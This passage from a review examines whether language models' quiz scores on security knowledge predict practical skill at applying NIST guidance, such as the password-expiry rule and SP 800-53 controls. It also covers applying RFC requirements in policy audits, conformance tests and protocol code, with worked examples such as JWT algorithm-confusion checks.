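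Finding the right text was harder. With an ordinary search for passages of similar meaning, the model scored 57.6%, slightly worse than with no search. Adding a keyword search raised this to 62.5%, and prioritising records with the same vulnerability number raised it to 72.7%. A relevant record did not always help. One statement was that a flaw affected Firefox for iOS. The search found a record listing the flaw in Focus for iOS, a different browser from the same company, but the model still got the answer wrong.

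The statements also made the search unusually easy, because many contained the vulnerability's number. Such clues are rare in practical work. The password-expiry setting, for example, doesn't mention NIST, so a model must already know that relevant guidance exists before it can look it up.

A designer can automate that decision. CTFAgent searches whenever the model opens code, and a similar system could search NIST's guidance whenever a model opens a configuration file. However, automatic searches can return irrelevant text. Ji and colleagues observed that inaccurate retrieval misled the model, and in Shao and colleagues' tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored lowest with the largest collection. The model still needs enough background knowledge to identify which passages apply.

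A model that only vaguely remembers that NIST has advice on password expiry can look up the exact wording. A question about the minimum prime size in the DLIES scheme therefore tests the kind of knowledge that lookup replaces best. It would be more useful to show a model several ordinary-looking settings and ask which it would check against a standard. Still, a model that remembers the exact figure must also know that a recommendation exists, so a high closed-book score is some evidence that it knows what to look up. A model with a low score may still know enough to search.

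Recent models lack even rough knowledge of some official guidance. *Semi-Automated Detection of Gaps in LLM Security Knowledge* (2026) tested five models from the GPT and Gemini families against the published advice of six consumer protection agencies, treating unstable answers as a sign of missing knowledge. GPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had a solid grasp of impostor scams, but all five models seemed to have gaps on identity theft, even though public advice on it is easy to find.

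How much this matters depends on the job. An agent auditing a system against a list of controls can look up each one without having to remember that it exists. An agent asked to set up a nightly backup has no such list, so it will look for rules on encryption only if it suspects they exist.

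## Applying NIST guidance: controls, policies and passwords

NIST's rule on periodic password changes is two sentences long, but an organisation has to write it into a policy, build it into the login software and check that the software follows it.

### The rule and its 2025 revision

In the third revision of SP 800-63B (2017), NIST advised that organisations "SHOULD NOT" make people change their passwords periodically. The fourth revision, *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), changed this to "SHALL NOT". Both revisions require organisations to force a change when there is evidence that a password is compromised.

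SHOULD NOT is only a recommendation, so a company whose passwords expire after 90 days could conform to the third revision on this point, but it can't conform to the fourth. Several nearby requirements also changed.

| Subject | Revision 3 (2017) | Revision 4 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic password changes | SHOULD NOT require | SHALL NOT require |
| Rules such as "include a digit and a symbol" | SHOULD NOT impose | SHALL NOT impose |
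| Minimum length of a password used alone | 8 characters | 15 characters |
| Minimum length with a second factor | 8 characters | 8 characters |
| Set of SP 800-53 controls to start from | Low, moderate or high, depending on the assurance level | Moderate at every level |

NIST's *Change Log* lists the longer minimum length but none of the other changes in this table. A model or person relying on the log would miss that the advice against periodic password changes had become a prohibition.

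The answer to CyberMetric's question "What is the recommended interval for changing passwords?" is the same under both revisions. The minimum password length changed, and anyone writing a question about it now has to specify whether there is a second factor.

Hickford (2024), in *Clarify recommendations about password expiration*, wrote that many security professionals he had worked with had missed the earlier advice and still thought NIST recommended password expiry. He asked NIST to add the sentence "Passwords SHALL NOT expire" to the draft of the fourth revision, but the final text doesn't include it.

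This is one person's experience, but Tihanyi and colleagues expected most models to make the same mistake, because most training documents predate the advice. A model drafting a password policy has learned from those same documents, and it isn't given a list of options that includes the newer rule.

### Four tests of the same rule

The quiz question is the easiest test, because the right answer is among the options.

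Suppose a company asks the model to write its password policy and doesn't mention expiry. The model might copy the 90-day limit found in many policies. It might instead leave out the limit but also omit the requirement to change a password when there is evidence of compromise. A usable policy would say who decides what counts as evidence and how soon the affected person must choose a new password.

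The third test is the login code. The old practice can take a single line:

`if password_age_days > 90: require_new_password()`

Deleting this line takes care of the first sentence of the rule. The second sentence needs a line of its own, such as:

`if password_compromised: require_new_password()`

It also needs a way to detect compromised passwords, such as regularly comparing them with lists of leaked ones. Two test accounts are enough for a basic check. The first has a two-year-old password with no sign of compromise, and its user should be able to log in normally. The second has a password that the company set yesterday and then marked as leaked, and its user should have to choose a new one. A model that removes every forced password change will pass with the first account and fail with the second.

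A model can also misapply a password policy on an existing system. On many Linux servers, the `PASS_MAX_DAYS` setting determines when passwords expire, but it applies only to new accounts. If a model changes only this setting and reports success, current employees' passwords will still follow their old limits.

The fourth test is an audit, in which the model looks for violations in the company's policy and settings. It must report a 90-day limit on password age as a fault without flagging similar-looking settings that NIST allows. At the lowest of three assurance levels, Temoshok and colleagues recommend that people log in again at least every 30 days. A "maximum age" of 30 days in a configuration file might be this limit on sessions, which NIST recommends, or a limit on passwords, which it forbids. The prohibition applies to passwords that a central system checks, while a PIN that only unlocks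 a person's own device falls under separate requirements.

A scanner can check some of a model's work on settings by comparing a machine with a configuration baseline, which is a published list of secure settings for a particular product. This is a good practical test of a model that repairs configurations, because nobody has to judge the wording of an answer. But a baseline may conflict with NIST's rule against routine password expiry. The US Defense Department's guide for Red Hat Enterprise Linux 8, for instance, has called for a maximum password lifetime of 60 days. A server that passes this check breaks NIST's rule, so the model has to find out which document governs the server before it changes anything.

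### How an agency selects, tailors and assesses a control

SP 800-53 contains about 1,000 controls in 20 families, and no agency applies them all to every system. An agency first rates the harm that would follow if a system's information leaked, became corrupted or was unavailable. Each rating is low, moderate or high, and the highest of the three determines the baseline, the standard set of controls from which the agency starts.

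The agency then tailors the baseline. It drops controls that don't apply, such as those for wireless networks in a system that has none. It can replace a control it can't implement with another that gives comparable protection, and add controls for unusual risks. Many controls also contain blanks for the agency to fill in, which is easy to get wrong. Control IA-5, which covers passwords and other means of logging in, has a blank for how often to change them. Writing "90 days" for passwords is a valid way to fill in the blank, but it breaks the rule in SP 800-63B. To avoid this mistake, a model has to connect the two documents without a cue from the blank or the text around it.

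After the agency has put the controls in place, assessors check them. The companion publication SP 800-53A gives assessors three methods:

- To *examine* is to study documents, settings and records. An assessor might read the password policy and look up the expiry setting on each server.
- To *interview* is to question the people involved. An assessor might ask the help desk what it does when someone reports a leaked password.
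- To *test* is to operate the system and compare what happens with what should happen, as with the two prepared accounts.

For each part of a control, the assessor records whether the evidence satisfies the requirement. Different assessment methods can give conflicting evidence. For example, the policy may prohibit password expiry and the administrator may believe it is turned off, but a forgotten old server may still require a test account to change its password.

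A quiz can test some of these steps much better than others.

| Step | Applied to the password rule | Can a quiz test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Know the requirement | Recall that NIST prohibits periodic changes | Yes |
| Select controls | Rate the system and find its baseline | Partly, if the question describes the system |
| Tailor | Fill in the blank in IA-5 and deal with a contract that demands expiry | Only with a detailed description of the organisation |
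| Implement | Write the policy and change every login system | No |
| Examine | Find a leftover limit among many files | Partly, with a short extract |
| Interview | Follow up a vague answer from the help desk | No |
| Test | Log in with the prepared accounts | No, though a question can ask for the expected result |

Software can look up which control goes with which threat, though remembering this seems like the kind of knowledge a quiz would test. In *SMSI*, a student project, Radaideh and Khreis (2026) built a program that turns a system description into a ranked list of SP 800-53 controls. They tried it on an invented hospital system with nine software components and 199 known vulnerabilities. In one version, a language model named the attack techniques that each vulnerability makes possible. Its first suggestion was right 51.8% of the time on a separate set of 419 vulnerabilities that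 attackers have exploited. The model never chose controls, because the program took them from a published table that links them to attack techniques, with help from a comparison of the texts. The weak point was interpreting the vulnerabilities, and remembering SP 800-53 better would not have helped with that.

### PACE: comparing policies with 1,007 controls

*AI-Assisted Cybersecurity Policy Assessment* (Saha and Shukla, 2026) tested models on part of the "examine" step. Its system, PACE, takes one SP 800-53 control at a time and classifies an organisation's written policies as covering it fully, partly or not at all. For example, a policy gives only partial coverage if it requires regular reviews of user access but doesn't say who carries them out or how often.

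PACE first searches the policies for the passages closest in meaning to the control. A language model then reads the control and these passages and chooses one of the three labels. If coverage is partial or absent, the model also lists what is missing and recommends additions. PACE keeps the passages with the label so that a human reviewer can check it.

Saha and Shukla used 1,007 controls and the real policies of two unnamed organisations, about 80,000 words for each. Two security researchers, with seven and four years' experience, independently labelled every control for both organisations and then settled their differences. Their initial agreement was 0.76 for the first organisation and 0.71 for the second, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. They disagreed mostly over whether the policies covered a control fully or only partly.

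The best of eight models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chose the experts' label for 90.7% of controls at the first organisation and 84.9% at the second, leaving about 94 and 152 wrong labels. The stronger models' errors were mostly between neighbouring labels, including at the boundary that had divided the experts, so competent people would probably disagree on some of them. But if a model labels partial coverage as full, the organisation won't know that it has a gap to fix.

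Saha and Shukla also compared PACE with five simpler methods, all using the same model. The next table gives each method's F1 score in per cent. A high F1 score means that the labels the model assigns are usually right and that it finds most of the controls that deserve each label.

| Method | First organisation | Second organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Give the model the policies without a search | 50.5 | 48.5 |
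| Search for whole documents | 51.8 | 51.1 |
| Search for passages by keyword | 56.0 | 54.3 |
| Search by meaning, then do everything in one step | 64.9 | 65.4 |
| Search by meaning, re-rank the results, then judge in one step | 74.2 | 69.8 |
| PACE | 88.5 | 82.3 |

The first and last rows use the same model, so its knowledge of NIST and its quiz score would have been the same in both. Its F1 score rose by 38 points at one organisation and 34 at the other because it received better evidence and worked in separate steps. Some of the gain over the one-step methods may come from the wording of the instructions, which has to change when the steps do. Either way, a buyer who knew only which model a product used could not have told whether the product would do this job well.

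Since PACE supplies the text of each control, the model doesn't have to reproduce it from memory. It mainly has to judge whether a passage is sufficient, which is a different task from recognising what NIST recommends. The models were also better at identifying missing elements than at recommending fixes. On a scale from 1 to 5, experts rated the lists of missing elements 4.3 and 4.1 on average at the two organisations, and the recommendations 3.7 and 3.5.

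Saha and Shukla did not quiz the models, but other researchers have reported CyberMetric scores for four of them. This table shows those scores and the models' accuracy with PACE, in per cent.

| Model | CyberMetric, 80 questions | CyberMetric, 500 questions | First organisation | Second organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.25 | 93.4 | 87.1 | 79.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 97.5 | – | 51.9 | 68.4 |
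| Llama 3.1 8B | – | 84.8 | 41.3 | 54.0 |
| Mistral 7B | – | 78.4 | 51.2 | 70.6 |

Qwen2.5 7B got one more question right than GPT-4o on the short quiz but was 35 points less accurate on the first organisation's policies. Llama 3.1 8B scored higher than Mistral 7B on the longer quiz but lower at both organisations. At the first organisation, Llama did worse than labelling every control "not covered", which would have been right 47.3% of the time.

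These comparisons are rough because the quiz scores come from three different teams, the versions of the models may differ, and the 80-question set is too easy to separate good models. GPT-4o leads on both the longer quiz and the policies, as we would expect if quiz scores predicted practical skill. Still, a quiz score of 97.5% evidently doesn't guarantee even moderate skill at checking policies.

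PACE deals only with documents, so an organisation whose policy forbids password expiry would get the same label whether or not its servers were configured to match. The study has no equivalent of an interview or a test, and Saha and Shukla intend PACE to support a human reviewer, who makes the final decision.

### ReCon: small models as auditors

Many small organisations can't afford to send every policy to a commercial model, or don't want to. *ReCon* (Negi, Jain and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested eight small open models on an ordinary desktop processor. The largest, Phi-4, has 14 billion parameters. The models judged whether written policies conformed to each of the 93 controls in ISO/IEC 27002, an international standard similar in purpose to SP 800-53. Three certified auditors each supplied a real set of policies and their own verdicts.

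One set conformed to all 93 controls, another to 55 and the third to 21. In total, 169 of the 279 verdicts were "conforms", so a model that approved everything without checking would agree with the auditors 61% of the time.

Balanced accuracy corrects for this. If *s* is the share of conforming controls that a model approves and *f* is the share of non-conforming controls that it rejects, balanced accuracy is

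(*s* + *f*)/2.

A model that approves everything has *s* = 100% and *f* = 0%, so it scores 50%, as does a model that rejects everything or guesses at random.

The best model, Granite 4.1 8B, reached 75.0%, and four of the eight were below 60%. Mistral 7B shows why the correction matters, because it agreed with the auditors about 66% of the time but had a balanced accuracy of only 54.6%.

Negi and colleagues tested no frontier models, so the 75.0% figure is weak evidence of what the strongest systems can do. In PACE, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's equivalent figures were 91.9% and 84.8%, averaged over three labels instead of two. The two studies used different standards, policies and experts, but the gap suggests that the small models had plenty of room to improve.

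Their mistakes were often elementary. The prompt contained both the ISO requirement and extracts from the policy, and several models confused the two. Gemma 3n reported that a policy covered data masking, the practice of hiding sensitive values, when only the requirement mentioned it. The models' stated confidence didn't help identify mistakes, since it mostly depended on which verdict they gave. In the examples that Negi and colleagues analysed, models typically gave 90 or 95 for "conforms" and 30 for "does not conform", whether or not the verdict was right.

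ReCon also allows an unusually direct comparison between knowing a standard and auditing against it, because Negi, Jain and Shukla had earlier measured how much of the guidance for the same 93 controls various small models could recall. ReCon's eight models include the six with the highest recall in that study. The table gives the recall and audit results in per cent.

| Model | Recall of ISO guidance | Balanced accuracy as auditor |
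|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 14B | 83.00 | 59.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 80.66 | 54.3 |
| Granite 4.1 3B | 80.26 | 73.4 |
| Gemma 3n | 79.72 | 52.4 |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 78.25 | 75.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 78.10 | 54.6 |

The rank correlation between the columns is about −0.09, so recall did not predict which of these six models would audit best. The other two models, Granite 3.3 and Llama 3.2, had lower recall than any in the table, but their audit scores of 68.0% and 64.4% were higher than those of four of the six.

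This is weaker evidence against transfer than it looks. Negi and colleagues picked the models for their high scores, so the highest and lowest recall in the table are only five points apart. Research on hiring has the same problem with restricted range. A model that remembered nothing about information security would surely do worse. Negi and colleagues also present the audit as a test of prior knowledge, but the prompt included the requirement, so the models needed less of that knowledge. Among small models that all know the standard fairly well, keeping the requirement separate from the evidence probably mattered more than slightly better recall.

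Red Hat's favourable verdict on Granite, which was based on CyberMetric scores, held up better. The three Granite models took the first three places in ReCon, so CyberMetric scores may have been a good guide to the right family of models. But Granite 3.3's balanced accuracy was 68.0%, which is far too low for it to audit anything unsupervised.

### How serious is a gap?

*Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (Pinto, Labaki and Miani, 2026) compares how models and people judge the seriousness of gaps found in a security assessment. The study used an invented supplier's answers to 18 questions, one for each of the CIS Controls, a prioritised list of safeguards from the Center for Internet Security. Most of the answers were reassuring, with some admitted weaknesses. Five models and 50 professionals rated the risk behind each answer from 0 to 10. Each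 model rated the full set five times, in separate conversations.

| Rater | Average risk | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 50 professionals | 3.60 | – |
| ChatGPT 5 | 2.92 | 0.82 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.87 | 0.80 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1.73 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.69 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 1.50 | 0.71 |

The models largely agreed about which answers were more worrying. Correlations between pairs of models, calculated from their published average ratings, range from 0.76 (ChatGPT 5 and Llama 4 Scout) to 0.96 (DeepSeek V3.1 and Claude Opus 4.1). The models agreed less about how worrying the answers were. When the supplier said it had an inventory of about 85% of its software, Gemini rated the risk at 5.8 and Claude at 3.2, while the professionals' average was 5.5.

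Such differences can change a decision. If a company rejected every supplier with an average risk above 3, it would reject this one based on the professionals' ratings but accept it based on those of any of the five models.

Pinto and colleagues conclude that the models underestimate risk. This conclusion assumes the professionals were right, but the study has no record of what happened to real suppliers with similar answers. The professionals also disagreed widely among themselves, and the standard deviation of their ratings averaged 2.44 points per question. Senior staff and specialists gave an average rating of 3.87, and the others 3.12. ChatGPT 5's average did not differ significantly from the less senior group's. The professionals may have discounted the supplier's claims about itself because they had seen such claims turn out to be false. That would be a good reason for higher ratings,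 but the study can't show whether it happened.

The researchers gave neither group a knowledge quiz, so the study can't show whether better-informed models rate risk more like experienced people. In separate tests, GPT-5, the model behind ChatGPT 5, did very well on CyberMetric's 80 questions. It also came closest to the professionals' average in this study, but one model isn't enough to establish a link.

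## Applying RFCs: writing, testing and auditing protocol code

A tester can check many RFC requirements more directly than NIST controls, by sending a program a message and observing its response. For one rule about login tokens, the quiz question, the code and the test are each a few lines long, but they require a model to do quite different things.

### One rule, from text to test

A JSON Web Token (JWT) is a short piece of text that a website can issue to a logged-in user. It contains claims, such as the user's name, and usually a signature that lets a server detect tampering. A header at the start names the signing algorithm, and anyone who holds the token can edit that header.

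*JSON Web Token Best Current Practices* (RFC 8725; Sheffer, Hardt and Jones, 2020) describes two attacks on libraries that trust the algorithm named in a token's header. In the first, the attacker changes the algorithm to "none", and some libraries then accept the token without checking any signature. The second exploits the difference between RS256, which signs with a private key and checks with a public one, and HS256, which uses one secret key for both. The attacker changes RS256 to HS256 and signs the forged token with the public key. A library that follows the header then checks the signature with the same public key and accepts the token.

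To prevent such attacks, a library "MUST enable the caller" (the application using it) "to specify a supported set of algorithms" and "MUST NOT use any other algorithms" for cryptographic operations.

A quiz question might ask which algorithms a library may use to check a token under RFC 8725, with these options:

- A. Any algorithm that the JWT standards define
- B. The algorithm named in the token's header
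- C. Any algorithm except "none"
- D. Only algorithms that the calling application allows

The answer is D. A model that has never read the RFC could pick it as the strictest option.

Here are three ways to write the code. Only the last one conforms.

```
# Version 1: follows the header
verify(token, key):
    return signature_ok(token, key, token.alg)

# Version 2: bans "none"
verify(token, key):
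    if token.alg == "none": return false
    return signature_ok(token, key, token.alg)

# Version 3: accepts only what the caller allows
verify(token, key, allowed):
    if token.alg not in allowed: return false
    if token.alg != key.alg: return false
    return signature_ok(token, key, token.alg)
```

The second check in version 3 enforces the related requirement that each key be used with only one algorithm. Without this check, a caller that allowed both RS256 and HS256 would still be vulnerable to the second attack.

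Version 2 has failed in real programs, although it looks like a reasonable repair. A draft revision of *JSON Web Token Best Current Practices* (Sheffer, Hardt and Jones, 2026) describes programs that banned only the exact spelling "none" but ignored capitalization when they later read the algorithm's name, so an attacker could get past the ban by writing "noNE".

Suppose that, in a conformance test, the caller allows only RS256 and `signature_ok` approves unsigned tokens marked "none" in any capitalization. The tester sends four tokens.

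| Token | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, signed with RS256 | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Unsigned, marked "none" | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| Unsigned, marked "noNE" | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| Marked HS256, signed with the public key | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |

A programmer who tried only valid tokens would see no difference between the three versions. The tester still needs a valid token, because a library that rejected everything would pass the other three tests. The tester also needs a second run in which the caller allows a different algorithm, because a library that always insisted on RS256 would pass all four tests but break the rule by giving the caller no choice.

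### What makes an RFC hard to apply

RFC 7519 defines the token, but the algorithm rule came later, in RFC 8725. Separate RFCs define the signature format and the algorithms. A programmer who implements RFC 7519 exactly as written can therefore miss the rule. Libraries currently SHOULD NOT accept "none" unless the caller explicitly asks for it, and the 2026 draft, which would replace RFC 8725, would change that SHOULD NOT to MUST NOT.

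The rules for other protocols are spread across more documents. Sun, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *iPanda*, counted 32 RFCs related to CoAP, a lightweight protocol for small devices. *AICCE* (2026) gives the example of IPv6, the current version of the internet's addressing protocol, for which RFC 8200 and many other documents revised and expanded RFC 2460. To check one protocol that connects language models to outside tools, *AgentRFC* (2026) had to gather 37 requirements from eight documents.

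In many protocols, the right response to a message also depends on state, such as whether a connection is closed, opening or open. In *RFCLLM*, Chen, Goldwasser and Nita-Rotaru (2026) tested eight models' understanding of protocol state with 1,482 questions about 16 protocols. They wrote out each protocol as a table of states and transitions and took the official answers from it. The models answered from memory, with RFC passages selected by a model or a person, or with the table itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest average score. These are its results in per cent.

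| Question | Memory | Passages selected by a model | Passages selected by a person | State table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happens next? | 48 | 49 | 59 | 95 |
| What condition causes this change of state? | 24 | 22 | 28 | 92 |
| What was the previous state? | 39 | 40 | 52 | 83 |
| What are all the paths between two states? | 19 | 23 | 26 | 79 |

The model could usually follow the rules once someone had extracted them from the text, but it did much worse when working from the text itself. Part of the gap may come from the grading, because a model with the table could copy the official wording, and one of the two graders for the first three kinds of question measured how similar the wording was.

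The text of an RFC is sometimes ambiguous. Chen and colleagues describe a case in RFC 9260, which defines SCTP, a protocol for carrying data between computers. Each side of an SCTP connection chooses a security number that the other side must include in its packets. If an unexpected connection request arrives at a certain stage, the receiver must reply with the "same parameters" as before. A careful reader could easily take this to mean the wrong one of the two numbers, and a program based on that reading would let an attacker inject forged packets and hijack the connection. A model that misunderstood the phrase would still correctly answer a quiz question about how the receiver must reply if the official answer were "with the same parameters".

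RFCs also leave some behaviour open. RFC 7515, which covers signatures, lets each application decide which algorithms to accept, so a conformance test can check that a library enforces that choice but not that the choice was wise. Two programs can behave differently without either breaking a rule. *CornerCase* (2026), a system that tests protocol programs at the limits of what an RFC permits, has a model judge whether such a difference is a violation or an acceptable variation.

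### RFCAudit: comparing code with the text

RFCAudit searches a program's code for departures from the RFC it implements. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2025) call it RFCScan in *An LLM Agent for Functional Bug Detection in Network Protocols*.

One of the bugs it found was in FRRouting, a widely used set of open-source routing programs. RFC 8966 covers the case where a router running the Babel protocol has lost every usable route to a destination but still has a stored route that it can't currently use. It requires the router to send a request that could make the stored route usable again. FRRouting's code never checked for such routes, so a router could stay cut off from the destination indefinitely. The bug doesn't crash the program, so a tool that looks for crashes would miss it.

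The relevant code was in several functions across two files, and nothing in the RFC indicates where to look. RFCAudit therefore starts by having a language model write a short description of every function, file and folder. It then takes one section of the RFC at a time and works through four steps:

1. The model uses the descriptions to find the functions that should implement the section.
2. It decides whether the code conforms, does not conform, or needs more context.
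3. If it needs more context, it requests related functions or definitions and decides again.
4. It reviews each suspected bug before reporting it.

Zheng and colleagues ran RFCAudit with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on six protocol programs from FRRouting and lwIP, a network package for small devices. The programs had between 5,200 and 17,300 lines of code. The system made 83 reports, and the researchers judged 68 of them correct. The correct reports covered 47 separate bugs, 40 of them new, and developers had confirmed or accepted fixes for 20 by the time the paper appeared. Checking a protocol took 81 minutes and cost about $5 on average.

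The researchers also removed parts of the system and compared it with GitHub Copilot, a commercial coding assistant. Every version in this table used the same model and received the same RFC sections.

| Version | Correct reports (%) | Separate bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Full RFCAudit | 81.9 | 47 |
| Without the descriptions | 51.4 | 26 |
| Without requests for more code | 44.7 | 35 |
| Without the final review | 35.7 | 44 |
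| Copilot | 19.9 | 26, from a sample |

The researchers checked only 166 of Copilot's 538 reports, and the rest probably contained more bugs, so the share of correct reports is a fairer comparison. A developer would have had to read about five Copilot reports to find one real bug, even though the researchers had told Copilot to report only bugs it was certain of. The difference was similar when both tools used GPT-4o on BFD, a protocol that detects broken links, where 20% of Copilot's sampled reports were correct, compared with 71% of RFCAudit's.

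Nobody knows how many bugs the six programs contain, so the study can't show what share RFCAudit found. In the Babel code, Copilot with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet found three previously reported bugs and RFCAudit found two, so RFCAudit missed at least one.

Another bug shows why an auditor needs the RFC's exact text. RFC 5880 requires a BFD program to match packets to sessions by an identifying number alone. FRRouting also checked the sender's address, so it could reject valid packets after a neighbour's address changed. Someone relying on general security knowledge might well have approved the extra check as a sensible precaution.

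### iPanda: writing and running conformance tests

iPanda writes conformance tests and runs them. It searches a specification for requirement words such as MUST and has a model turn each paragraph that contains one into a written test case, with steps and an expected result. The model then writes a program for each participant, such as a client and a server, and decides which should start first. iPanda runs the programs, returns any error messages to the model, and lets it revise its code for up to six rounds.

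Sun and colleagues tested two Python libraries, aiocoap for CoAP and rsocket-py for RSocket. RSocket is a protocol for streaming data that has a published specification but no RFC. They used 231 test cases from 11 CoAP RFCs and 62 from the RSocket specification. GPT-4o's knowledge of aiocoap was already good, so iPanda gave it no extra information. Its knowledge of rsocket-py was much weaker, so iPanda retrieved relevant parts of that library's source code. The table shows the percentage of test cases for which GPT-4o produced a successful program.

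| Version | CoAP | RSocket |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 17.32 | 11.29 |
| One attempt, with library code | – | 3.23 |
| Revision, without library code | 80.95 | 14.51 |
| Revision, with library code | – | 38.71 |

Revision helped the other models too. On the CoAP cases, DeepSeek-V3 rose from 9.52% to 57.14%, and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B from 3.03% to 32.03%. The much smaller Qwen model did better with iPanda than GPT-4o did on its own.

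The gain came partly from the error messages, which the model could use to decide what to change, and not just from having more attempts. In a separate experiment with GPT-4o, six independent attempts raised the number of successful CoAP cases from 31 to 89, while six rounds of revision raised it to 182.

The library code helped only when the model could also revise its work. With a single attempt, the code seems to have reduced the number of successes from seven to two, though these counts are small. Sun and colleagues describe that version as better than the baseline, but their results show it did worse.

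The success rate is also an odd measure of skill at conformance testing. A test case succeeds if the program runs and the library behaves as the specification requires, so a test that correctly exposed a violation would count as a failure. Many failures involved RFC 9177, which aiocoap does not support. The 81% may therefore understate how often GPT-4o wrote a sound test. It could also overstate it, because iPanda has the model itself decide whether the result meets the requirement.

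### NeTestLLM: from an RFC to a configured router

Testing a router also requires configuring it. *Automated Network Protocol Testing with LLM Agents* (Wei, Chi and colleagues, 2025) describes NeTestLLM, a system built to do both for OSPF, RIP and BGP, protocols that routers use to exchange information about routes. One model, Qwen-Max, divides an RFC into functions, extracts message fields, states and sequences, and writes test cases in ordinary language. An agent that combines Claude Code with another model, GLM-4.5, turns each case into a script for a testing instrument and configuration commands for the router. It then runs them and corrects its mistakes.

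NeTestLLM generated 4,632 test cases. Wei and colleagues compared them with previously reported bugs in FRRouting and found that the tests covered 41, while existing Chinese test standards covered 11. One of the 41 stopped a BGP timer too early, so a router could wait forever for a neighbour that had gone silent. At least four of the generated tests would catch it. But the researchers matched tests to bugs using keyword filters, a language model and human review, which is weaker evidence than running the tests on the faulty versions. A collection of several thousand tests is also likely to cover more bugs than a smaller one.

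Wei and colleagues used 29 test cases from industry for the scripts and configurations. The basic agent produced 19 valid scripts and 20 valid configurations, which rose to 26 and 27 when three helper agents were added. One helper records past errors and their solutions, another summarises manuals, and the third breaks down the task. Most of the gain came from the helper that records errors, which alone raised the totals to 25 and 26.

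The helpers may have improved on the basic agent less than iPanda improved on a single attempt because the basic agent could already run what it wrote and look things up. They mostly provided knowledge of particular equipment. A model that had memorised the whole BGP specification would still need the manual for the Huawei switch used in these tests.

### Agents that write the whole program

The models in these three systems date from 2025 or earlier. *When Talk Isn't Code* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 mostly newer models on writing protocol programs from scratch. Each model used the same coding agent to write four kinds of program: a DNS resolver (which looks up the addresses of websites), a program that reassembles fragmented packets, a forwarder for web requests, and a firewall.

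In the fullest version of the experiment, the models received short specifications instead of complete RFCs. One described what the program had to do, and another listed security rules. The agent could run a few functional tests and repair its program, but it never saw the attacks the researchers would use. Qwen-Max-3.8 failed to produce a resolver in the time allowed, so the DNS results cover 14 models.

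All the finished fragment, web and firewall programs passed every functional test, and each model's resolvers passed at least 88% of theirs. Six models, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi 3, wrote programs that blocked every attack except one against the resolver, and the specification did not mention the defence against that attack.

In the defence, called 0x20, a resolver sends each name with random capitals, as in "eXaMPle.cOm", and accepts only a reply with the same capitals. An attacker who can't see the request has to guess them. Resolvers have used 0x20 since 2008. When Li and colleagues asked which security checks a resolver needs, 13 of the 14 models named 0x20 in at least one of three answers, but none of the 42 resolvers the models wrote included it.

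The researchers then added a paragraph to the specification to require the defence. The attack had succeeded against all 42 original resolvers, but succeeded in only 13 of 38 conclusive tests of the new ones. Resolvers written by five of the models blocked it every time, while those written by Kimi 2.6 and MiniMax 2.5 never did.

Models also sometimes failed to implement a written rule. The specification required resolvers to limit how long they keep an answer, but seven of the 14 models wrote at least one resolver that failed the test of this rule. The functional tests did not check it. Programs that passed the functional tests could still be insecure. Without the full list of security rules, Kimi 2.6 wrote three fragment programs that passed every functional test the agent could run, but 22 of 25 attacks on them succeeded. When it had the full list, two of 27 attacks on its programs succeeded.

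Li and colleagues also compared the security checks that models named with those in the programs they wrote, covering five checks and 68 combinations of a model and a check. In 64 combinations the model usually named the check, but in 22 of those 64 its programs lacked the check or applied it unreliably. Naming the checks was too easy to be a good test of knowledge, much like CyberMetric's 80-question set. In the other four combinations, the model did not usually name the check and its program lacked it. These four are weak evidence that knowledge is necessary, because three of them involved 0x20, which no model implemented until the specification required it.

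These programs were small, with a median of 224 lines, and the researchers had already picked out the rules. The experiment shows that the best models can turn a clear list of requirements into working code, but not that they could extract the same list from 32 RFCs or implement it in a program the size of FRRouting.

### What memory adds when the text is available

RFCAudit, iPanda and NeTestLLM gave the model the text it needed. Their results show that models can apply a supplied requirement to real software, often quite reliably, when supporting software finds the relevant code, runs the tests and returns the errors. The main experiments compared versions of this supporting software or different models, but none compared a model that had memorised the RFC with an otherwise identical one that hadn't.

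Supplying the text does not remove the influence of memory either. Most of these specifications had been public for years, and the models had probably trained on them and on programs that implement them. A model that reads an unclear sentence about DHCP, which assigns addresses to computers on a network, may interpret it correctly because it remembers how DHCP programs behave. These studies can't show how much good performance with the text depends on memory.

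Chen and colleagues compared models' performance from memory and with supplied text, but only on answering questions. For questions about what happens next in a protocol, the eight models' scores from memory had a rank correlation of about 0.90 with their scores when given passages selected by a person. Remembering a protocol may have helped a model understand its RFC, but general capability could also explain the correlation.

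Li and colleagues ran the closest test with working code. The specification for the fragment programs said to discard any packet whose fragments overlap, and they deleted that rule. Every model that answered their question about security checks had named it. New programs written from the edited specification still blocked 72 of 76 attacks that used overlapping fragments. The models may have supplied the rule from memory, but the agent also received a note listing security properties, which may still have included the rule.

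If memory was responsible, it worked for overlapping fragments and failed completely for 0x20, possibly because anyone writing a program to join fragments is likely to wonder what to do when two of them cover the same bytes. But a resolver works without 0x20's random capitals, so nothing in the task would bring that defence to mind.

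## Whether quiz rankings match rankings on practical tasks

Researchers can measure how well a quiz predicts practical performance by comparing how the same models rank on the quiz and on practical tasks.

### Measuring agreement between two rankings

A rank correlation measures how well two orders agree. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. For *n* models with no ties, the usual version (Spearman's) is

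*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Models that tie share the average of the ranks they would have taken. In that case the formula is only approximate, and the exact value is the ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks.

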